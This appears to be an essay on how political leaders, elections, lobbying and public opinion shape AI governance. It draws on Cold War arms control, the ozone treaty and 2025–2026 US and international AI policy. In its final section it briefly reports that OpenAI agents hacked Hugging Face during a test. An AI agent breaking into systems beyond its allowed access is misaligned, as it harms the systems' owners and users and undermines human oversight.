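A leader who negotiates with another country also has to negotiate at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. The leader bargains with foreign leaders at one level and, at the other, with the legislators, agencies, companies and voters whose support the leader needs. Each country's "win-set" is the range of international agreements that people at home would accept, and a deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

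Suppose that Beijing would let inspectors into its data centres if Washington allowed it to buy at least 300,000 advanced chips a year. The US president agrees, and now needs the Senate. Imagine that senators divide as follows:

| Senators | Most chips a year they would accept | Running total of support at that level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 1 million | 40 |
| 22 | 500,000 | 62 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 67 |
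| 33 | None | – |

A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, which is 67 if all 100 vote. At 300,000 chips it gets 62 votes and fails, although both leaders and most senators want it. It would pass if seven opponents missed the vote, since 62 is two thirds of 93. Under the 60-vote threshold the Senate normally uses for ordinary laws, the same deal would pass with any number up to 500,000 chips.

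A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If Beijing would settle for 150,000 chips, the president can truthfully say that the Senate will accept no more than 200,000, and gets a better deal than if the Senate were more generous. American negotiators used this argument in the 1970s, when they warned Panama that any new canal treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. But the other side may refuse to go that low, or doubt that the president can deliver. When a leader breaks a promise because the legislature won't ratify it, Putnam calls this "involuntary defection". Woodrow Wilson believed deeply in the Treaty of Versailles and toured the country to win support for it, but the Senate rejected it.

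Autocrats also have to negotiate at home over international agreements. Xi Jinping does not need the 67 Senate votes a US president needs for a treaty, but he does need security officials and provincial governments to cooperate with inspectors.

Foreign pressure can help a leader overcome opposition at home. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices and Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, promised to stimulate his economy. Both faced strong domestic opposition, and Schmidt privately wanted the stimulus that he let others push him into. Putnam argues that neither leader would have been likely to act without the summit, but that the deal also depended on a powerful minority inside each government that already favoured it. By that reasoning, a foreign appeal on AI will have the most effect when some officials in Washington or Beijing are already looking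 for a reason to act.

### Treaties and quicker agreements

Presidents can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty by making an executive agreement, which also binds the country under international law. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) explains that the United States makes most of its international commitments outside the treaty process. Congress approves some executive agreements by ordinary majorities in both houses, while others rest on the president's existing powers. A president can also sign a non-binding document, which carries only political and moral pressure to comply.

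Agreements that bypass the Senate are quicker to make but easier to abandon. Barack Obama joined the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, and Donald Trump left it in May 2018. Obama also joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote. Trump took the United States out in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office. If each presidential election has an even chance of electing an opponent of a deal, an agreement that any president can leave has a one-in-eight chance of surviving three elections. A Chinese leader deciding whether to dismantle a data centre under such an agreement would have to consider the risk that a later president would withdraw.

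Treaties can also be undone. Presidents have withdrawn from several without asking the Senate, and the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* notes that Congress can override a treaty in domestic law, although doing so breaks the country's international obligation. But a two-thirds Senate vote shows that many members of both parties supported the deal, which makes a quick reversal less likely.

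An executive agreement also cannot always change what companies must do. A president could promise Beijing a cap on training runs, but if no existing law let the government enforce the cap, Congress would have to pass a new law. A president who made the agreement without the Senate might therefore still need its votes to enforce it.

### Reagan, Gorbachev and nuclear weapons

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles. People who hope for a deal on AI often point to this treaty as proof that two determined leaders can end a race.

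Reagan's convictions mattered, because few other presidents would have taken the idea of abolishing nuclear weapons as far as he did. He thought nuclear deterrence was immoral, and he alarmed many of his aides by telling them he wanted to eliminate the weapons. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Gorbachev nearly agreed in principle to do so, but the talks collapsed over Reagan's plan for missile defences in space.

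Public pressure is a competing explanation for Reagan's shift on nuclear weapons. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in New York in June 1982 for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and huge crowds in Western Europe protested against new American missiles. These movements probably encouraged Reagan to propose talks and soften his language. But the United States still deployed the missiles in 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

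The Soviet Union also had economic reasons to want a deal. Its economy was growing slowly, its armed forces consumed a very large share of output, and the price of its oil exports collapsed in 1986. But poverty doesn't force a government to disarm. North Korea built nuclear weapons even though it was much poorer than the Soviet Union had been.

The order of events helps to separate these explanations. Three Soviet leaders died in office between November 1982 and March 1985. Yuri Andropov succeeded Leonid Brezhnev, and Konstantin Chernenko succeeded Andropov, without any breakthrough on arms. Reagan had held the same views since taking office, and the Soviet economy had been struggling for years. Gorbachev took over after Chernenko's death, and within two years he had stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles also limit American missile defences.

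Gorbachev's beliefs therefore probably explain much of the change in Soviet arms control policy. He was also lucky. In May 1987 a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss his defence minister and weaken military opponents of his policies. The case is imperfect evidence of a leader's influence, because the Politburo chose Gorbachev partly to fix the economic problems that made arms control attractive. But other candidates could have tried to fix them without giving up so many missiles.

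Reagan's part in the agreement depended on his reputation as well as his beliefs. Carter signed an arms treaty in 1979 but could not get it through the Senate. Reagan's treaty passed by 93 votes to five, partly because it was hard to call a lifelong anti-communist soft on Moscow. A president known to voters as a champion of the AI industry might have a similar advantage in limiting it.

### Thatcher and the ozone layer

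Margaret Thatcher had been a research chemist before she entered politics, and admirers credit her training for Britain's support of a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals. She hosted an international conference on the ozone layer in March 1989. In June 1990 governments met in London and agreed that industrial countries would stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2000. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries do without them, which made it easier for China and India to join.

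Margaret Thatcher's training as a chemist did not stop her government from resisting deep cuts in CFCs in 1986 and 1987. ICI, a British company, was a major producer of CFCs, and British negotiators sought weaker limits than the United States wanted. Ministers already had reason to worry, because British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985.

By 1988 the evidence that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer was much stronger, and campaigners were persuading British shoppers to avoid aerosols that contained them. In March of that year the American company DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. ICI, the main British producer, was developing substitutes and had found a way to profit from a ban before Thatcher changed her position.

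She still seems to have sped up an agreement that industry had already made possible. A less interested prime minister might have accepted the new limits without recruiting other countries, and her scientific background probably made her quicker to trust the evidence.

Thatcher also took up climate change. At the UN in November 1989, she called for a climate convention, and governments signed one in 1992. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. She had much the same convictions on both subjects, but companies could replace CFCs cheaply, while almost every industry depended on coal, oil or gas. Limits on frontier AI look more like limits on fossil fuels, since no substitute offers developers the same profits.

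### AI policy after a change of leader

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also gave dozens of federal agencies tasks, such as writing guidance on testing. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but did not finish it before Biden left office. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

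This is fairly good evidence that an election can change AI policy. Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, and Kamala Harris, whom he defeated, had helped promote it. The effect on developers is harder to see. The largest companies kept testing their models and publishing safety reports, and none is known to have started a more dangerous project because the reporting requirement ended.

Trump later changed his policy while still in office. In June 2026, after Anthropic had shown what its Mythos model could do, he set up voluntary government testing of powerful models before release. His beliefs about regulation seem to have changed much less. In September, the vice president was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A new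 and obvious danger had made the administration consider testing again, and the president's views helped make it voluntary.

Other policies have had mixed fortunes when leaders changed:

| Policy | What supported it | What happened under the next leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's 2023 order | The president's signature | Trump revoked it on his first day |
| The US AI Safety Institute | Specialist staff and testing agreements with developers | The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, dropped "safety" from the title and kept testing models |
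| US chip export controls | A 2018 law, detailed rules and distrust of China in both parties | Trump kept the system but repeatedly changed which chips China could buy |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A law passed in December 2024 with support from both main parties | It took effect in January 2026 under Lee Jae-myung, who had replaced Yoon Suk Yeol |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | A bill that Parliament never passed | It lapsed in January 2025, and Mark Carney's government did not revive it in that form |

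Britain's testing institute also outlasted the prime minister who created it. The initiatives that survived a change of leader had staff, a law behind them or support from more than one party. They also tended to serve goals that the next leader shared. A testing centre can help a president who worries about Chinese hackers or one who worries about losing control of AI, which may explain why the American institute was renamed but continued its work.

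### What makes a decision last

Passing a law is usually the best way to protect a policy from a new leader. Opponents who want to repeal a law in the United States normally need the House, 60 senators and the president, whereas a president can revoke an executive order alone. But a president can decline to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and Trump then postponed enforcement for about a year while he arranged a sale. A law on dangerous AI would be harder for a president to ignore if it let state governments or injured people sue.

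Institutions last because they have employees, budgets and skills that a new government may find useful, but they can gradually lose their purpose. A leader who would face criticism for closing a testing centre can instead cut its funding, change its priorities or appoint a director who doesn't publish bad news. Regular public reports and a budget set several years ahead would make it harder to weaken the centre quietly.

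Leaving a treaty also has consequences abroad, because other countries may stop keeping their own promises. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was in force for 31 years, far longer than the Iran deal, and lasted through the end of the Soviet Union and five changes of American president. Trump withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. But treaties can also lock in bad rules. A cap on computation would need regular revision, so negotiators would have to find a way to update it without a new Senate vote each time.

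Industry investment may be the most dependable support for a policy. Once chemical companies had built factories for CFC substitutes, they had good reason to oppose bringing CFCs back. In AI, most investment creates opposition to restrictions. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres that will pay off only if people use more and more AI, and each new data centre adds investors, builders and local politicians who would lose from a halt.

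A leader could try to create some opposing interests by requiring outside testing, secure chips and insurance, which would give auditors, hardware makers and insurers a reason to defend the rules. These companies would be much smaller than Nvidia or OpenAI, and they might lobby for expensive tests that do little for safety. But a successor who wanted to scrap the rules would at least have to argue with businesses that had hired people and built equipment to carry them out.

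## Whether a concerned leader can be elected or persuaded

A different president might well make different AI policy, but people who fear a catastrophe have to get a concerned candidate elected or persuade someone already in office. Either approach works only if a politician with a realistic chance of power takes the risk seriously, wins or keeps office, puts the risk ahead of other business and chooses a policy that helps, all before the danger arrives.

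### A chain of five steps

If each of those five steps has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The 50% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all five |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

The steps also share causes, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance of an alarming but survivable AI accident in the next two years. Each step has an 80% chance of success if the accident happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Each step still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance that all five succeed is about 16%, compared with about 3% if the steps were independent.

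The same accident might also mean that little time is left. If the chance of acting in time is 20% after an accident and 80% without one, and the chances of the other four steps stay the same, the overall chance falls back to about 4%. Making one step more likely can also make another less likely. For example, a candidate who talks about human extinction may be more likely to act in office but less likely to be elected.

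A donor should care about how much a campaign changes the overall chance of success. Raising the chance of one step from 50% to 60% raises the overall chance from 3.1% to 3.8%. That could still be worth the money if the policy prevented a catastrophe. But a president who takes the risk seriously could also choose a harmful policy, such as racing to build superintelligence before China does.

### The 2019 debate about Andrew Yang

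In 2019 people argued about a plan of this kind on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. *X-risk dollars → Andrew Yang?* suggested that donors worried about existential risk from AI should support the campaign of Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur seeking the Democratic nomination for president. Yang was best known for warning that automation would destroy jobs, but he had also acknowledged the existential risk.

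Influencing the election looked cheap. Tom Steyer, a billionaire running against Yang, had spent $7 million on advertisements in the early primary states, apparently to great effect, and a candidate needed only 15% of the vote in an Iowa caucus to win delegates. The proposer did not think it was obvious whether to give another $20 million to MIRI or raise Yang's chance of the presidency by, say, five percentage points.

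Spending $20 million probably would not have raised a candidate's chance of winning by five percentage points. Yang dropped out in February 2020 without winning a delegate, and Steyer won none after spending more than $300 million of his own money. If $20 million had bought five points, and the three steps after winning office each had a 50% chance, the chance of a helpful policy in time would have risen by about 0.6 points, at a cost of $32 million per point.

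Some of Yang's supporters preferred a president who had thought about AI to one who hadn't, even without a particular policy in mind. One thought that in 20 years there might be specific proposals to put to the president, who would be more likely to spend a weekend discussing AI with Yang if Yang had once been president too. The most ambitious suggestion was a treaty banning research into artificial general intelligence. Yang could start by inviting leading researchers to the White House to talk to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist concerned about the danger. Few researchers were trying to build general AI in 2019, so a ban would have met less resistance then than later. Critics replied that such research was hard to define, that a ban would be hard to reverse and that getting general AI sooner might be worth the risk.

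The critics mainly objected that nobody had useful advice for a president. They cited Tom Kalil, a former science policy adviser to Barack Obama, who had warned that officials in the executive branch cannot invent policies for people who only persuade them to care about an issue. A president who felt obliged to "do something", especially after making a promise to a donor, might do harm.

Critics also feared that Democrats and Republicans would take opposite sides on AI, as they had on climate change. Supporters answered that partisan campaigns had produced many major policies, and that politicians easily ignore an idea everyone mildly likes.

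A third worry was that presidential attention would bring a rush of money and status-seekers into a young field with few agreed standards. One participant thought this had happened to nanotechnology, where the original problem was how to build things atom by atom. Funders could not tell people working on that problem from people who had relabelled other work, and the original problem lost out.

Finally, sceptics doubted that presidents could change scientists' minds. Two presidents had opposed mainstream climate science without changing climate scientists' views. The person who suggested the treaty partly conceded this point.

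Events have weakened the objection about advice more than the others. A president who wanted to act today could start from the Institute for Law & AI's survey of existing powers, the three bills in Congress, or MIRI's model treaty. Some of these ideas may be bad, but they are specific enough for officials to work on.

The worry about a rush of money matters less now because the money came anyway, mostly from investors and AI companies. But the prediction about relabelling was perceptive. In June 2026 the commerce secretary used "alignment" to mean a model's fit with American interests, which is quite different from what the field's founders meant.

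A president can now affect frontier AI research without persuading any researchers, because the work depends on data centres that cost billions of dollars and belong to a few companies. Changing minds is still difficult. At the UN on 22 September, Donald Trump mocked people who warned about AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic returned there the next day with more warnings.

### Influencing the 2028 primaries

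Some people who worry about AI hope to influence the 2028 presidential primaries. They want to persuade politicians in both parties who already have a chance of winning, and explain how the issue could win votes, because they don't expect to get an unknown candidate who shares their worries elected in two years. Candidates will spend much of 2027 hiring advisers and writing platforms. A politician with no firm view of AI may come to believe a position after defending it for a year, particularly if some of those advisers are worried about AI.

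Early contests can also draw few voters. About 110,000 people voted in Iowa's Republican caucuses in January 2024, and Trump won with about 56,000 votes.

Advocates of this approach expect the government to intervene once the danger becomes obvious. Governments did the same with Covid-19, when many that had done little in January 2020 had closed schools and businesses by the end of March. Trump's sudden interest in AI testing after Anthropic announced Mythos fits this pattern. If the advocates are right, the next president may well take some control of frontier AI even if the campaign is about other issues, and it would help to have a president who had thought about it beforehand.

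They also think the president will take the risk seriously because the president's own survival is at stake. Most campaigners ask politicians to care about other people's problems, but an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the president's family too. The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports this. No leader has started a nuclear war between great powers, but fear of one did not stop American and Soviet leaders from building tens of thousands of warheads.

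Sceptics reply that every successful politician has met dozens of groups that each consider their own cause the world's most urgent, and has learned to listen politely without acting. Politicians without technical training also struggle to tell a real warning from an exaggerated one. The sceptics would therefore start with harm that AI has already done and quietly take a detailed plan to officials in both parties. They think a candidate who brings up AI safety in a speech will probably use it to attack the other party.

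The likely contenders have given mixed signals. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has proposed halting data-centre construction until Congress protects workers and creates a system for reviewing new models.

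Ocasio-Cortez's proposal could slow frontier AI development more than many plans by people who fear extinction. A leader might therefore help without being concerned about catastrophic risk, if worries about jobs or corporate power led to the same policy. But such a leader might drop the policy once companies offered workers enough.

Time may be the biggest problem. The next president takes office on 20 January 2029. If a dangerous capability is 24 months away from early December 2026, as in the earlier example, it will arrive more than six weeks before the inauguration. Campaign promises might push Trump or Congress to act sooner, but electing a concerned president makes much more sense for someone who expects the danger in the 2030s.

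### What voters want and what decides their votes

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) suggests that a concerned candidate would have plenty of sympathisers. It reports a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, in which 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The differences between the parties were small.

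The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full questions, and some of their wording made agreement easy. One statement, which 84% accepted, combined a claim that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI with a demand that Congress address it. Respondents who agreed with only one part could not say so. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them.

The institute's forced-choice questions are more informative. Voters preferred mandatory safeguards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and preferred them to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative to a ban was no regulation, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. Support for government safety testing was lower, at 59% to 23%, in a question that also mentioned critics' worries about government influence and slower development.

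A president who wanted to race to develop powerful AI could find support in the same survey. When respondents were asked about their priorities, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers freedom to innovate. Cooperation with other countries on safety standards had 55% support overall, but only 49% among Republicans.

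The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, so the stated margin of error of 4.2 points probably understates the uncertainty. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, provides an independent check. It reports using a probability-based panel, whose organisers select people at random instead of taking volunteers. The survey company Verasight asked about specific powers in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

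Two other surveys instead measured which issues people prioritize. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) had voters in competitive districts pick the most important issue from a list. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026) tracks answers to an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?"

| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
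| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 65% say "too little" |
| Verasight, July 2026 | 1,690 adults | Federal authority to block a risky AI system | 80% in favour |
| Navigator, May 2026 | 1,500 likely voters in battleground districts | The issue Congress should make its top priority | 1% choose AI |
| Gallup, September 2026 | US adults | The country's most important problem, in their own words | 1% name advances in computers or technology |

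Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but very few name AI as the top problem. In Gallup's September survey, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Less than 0.5% named technology from May to July, and 1% did in August, so the summer's AI incidents had made little difference by then. The September survey may have come too early to capture the effect of that month's warnings.

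November's midterm elections followed the same pattern. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, found that about four in ten considered the economy the most important issue and three in ten the state of democracy. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters in a Pew Research Center survey called the economy very important to their vote, while 73% said the same of the future of democracy and 68% of healthcare. A voter can be worried about AI and still consider several other issues more important.

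Voters who choose on AI alone can matter in a close race even if they are only 1% of the electorate. If 80% of them prefer the candidate who promises regulation, that candidate gains 0.6 percentage points over the opponent. For comparison, Trump won Wisconsin by about 0.9 points in 2024. But the gain disappears if both candidates make the same promise, which is quite likely when the promise is popular and vague.

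#### Data centres

Voters feel more strongly about the data centres that run AI. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of registered voters disliked officials who supported data centres in their area, while 8% liked such officials. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reported that exit polls in November also found big majorities against local data centres.

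A candidate could win votes by opposing data centres without doing anything about loss of control of AI, because a developer that cannot build in Virginia may build in Texas or abroad. The AI Policy Institute found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was allowing them with safeguards, so public opposition may be easier to settle than advocates of a halt would like.

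#### Whether AI could become a leading issue

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. Public priorities can change fast. In December 2006, almost two years before a presidential election, 16% of Americans told Gallup that the country's main problem was economic. By November 2008, 77% did. But by then millions of people had lost jobs, homes or savings. An AI accident that frightened experts without hurting many voters might have a much smaller effect.

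Politicians also have to notice that voters care. In April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). An adviser who believes those numbers will probably tell a candidate to talk about the cost of living.

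The parties had not clearly divided over AI by the summer. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,554 adults in July, and 51% said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. A concerned candidate could therefore come from either party, but the parties could still split later. In 1997 Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell pollsters that global warming had begun, and by 2008 the gap between them was more than 30 percentage points. Trump has already compared AI warnings to climate warnings.

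### Persuading people already in office

Persuading a sitting leader avoids the difficulty of winning an election. Rishi Sunak is probably the best example. In May 2023, as Britain's prime minister, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the statement afterwards mentioned existential threats. Two weeks later he announced the summit that led to Britain's testing institute. He needed little persuading because he was already interested in technology and wanted Britain to be prominent in it.

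Leaders can also change their minds for unexpected reasons. Bruce Reed, an aide to Joe Biden, said that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about before he signed his 2023 executive order.

ControlAI briefs legislators one at a time. It had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians by May 2025, and by that December more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. It has since planned to spend 60% of its advertising budget in the United States.

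A donor can work out roughly what ControlAI spends per briefing or public supporter, but those figures are of little use in estimating the cost of securing a ban on superintelligence. A backbencher risks almost nothing by signing a statement, but might have to defy party leaders and large companies to vote for a ban. No country has passed such a ban, so nobody has data on how many signatures lead to one. Any estimate of the chance of success on a given budget therefore depends mostly on judgment about the steps between signatures and a ban.

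In Britain, the briefings may have prepared Parliament for Andy Burnham's warning in November 2026 about losing control of AI. The government's own scientists, whose letter he relied on, seem to have prompted the warning more directly. Burnham promised to seek an international agreement but did not announce a law that would bind developers in Britain.

#### Lobbying and campaign money

The AI industry can spend far more on persuasion. Meta spent about $24 million on U.S. federal lobbying on all subjects in 2024. OpenAI spent $1.8 million, nearly seven times as much as the year before.

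Campaign spending is larger still. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is a lot by the standards of AI safety groups, but about a fifth of Leading the Future's initial commitments.

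The cryptocurrency industry had already shown how such money can work on a subject few voters care about. In 2024 its main political group, Fairshake, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, on advertisements attacking her character without mentioning cryptocurrency. Porter lost, but she was already behind, so it is hard to know whether the money decided the race. Still, other politicians could see the risk of opposing the industry. A candidate who campaigned on AI safety could face similar advertisements about taxes or crime.

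Political donors do not always get what they want. Adam Schiff, who won that Senate seat, later proposed requiring government approval for advanced AI models. Industry donations could also hurt a candidate if voters dislike AI companies enough for an opponent to campaign against them.

California's AI safety bills show how lobbying can delay and weaken a policy without stopping it. In 2024 the legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later leaves out the shutdown requirement but requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Persuasion changed policy, although supporters of the first bill got much less than they had asked for.

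### What the Hugging Face incident changed

An incident can get a politician's attention when briefings have failed. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test in the summer of 2026, a UN scientific panel examined the case and warned of a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Leaders then discussed AI at length at the UN General Assembly in September (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

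For most of those leaders, there is little evidence that the incident changed their minds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for more oversight of AI, but he had already warned about it in his first General Assembly address a decade earlier. Emmanuel Macron spoke about protecting children, which had little to do with runaway agents. Burnham wanted a single set of global principles, but he had been prime minister only since July, so he had hardly any record in that office to compare this with. Alexander Stubb said countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred cooperation.

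Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, is more likely to have really changed, because he began calling other leaders shortly before he and Stubb launched their joint appeal. But he acted after both the hack and Evan Hubinger's public warning about extinction weeks later. Both may have influenced him, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

Trump moved the other way, at least in public. His June order on voluntary testing came before the incident, and in September he rejected global control of AI less than an hour after Guterres had asked for more oversight. Henry Hoffmann, chair of computer science at the University of Chicago, complained to Borenstein that Guterres had made the issue sound like a science-fiction film and Trump had treated it as a non-issue, so people took sides instead of discussing how to control the technology.

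A speech becomes policy when somebody gains a new duty, power or budget. By that standard, the incident had changed very little by early December. The closest thing to a direct response was the developers' shutdown promise in the Paris declaration, and no government can punish a company for breaking it. In the United States, the bills that would create real duties were still pending in Congress.

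In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti (2026), thinks governments have had enough warnings and urges them to act now instead of waiting for another. This is sensible because the next accident could be much worse. But governments often wait, and then turn to whatever proposal is ready.

US Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, but by the summer of 1962 his colleagues had badly weakened his bill to regulate them. Then newspapers reported how narrowly the United States had avoided approving thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. Congress unanimously passed a stronger bill that October. Its best-known requirement, that companies prove their drugs work, came from Kefauver's earlier campaign and would not by itself have prevented the birth defects. An AI accident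 could likewise help pass whichever bill already had sponsors, even if it did little to address the accident's cause.
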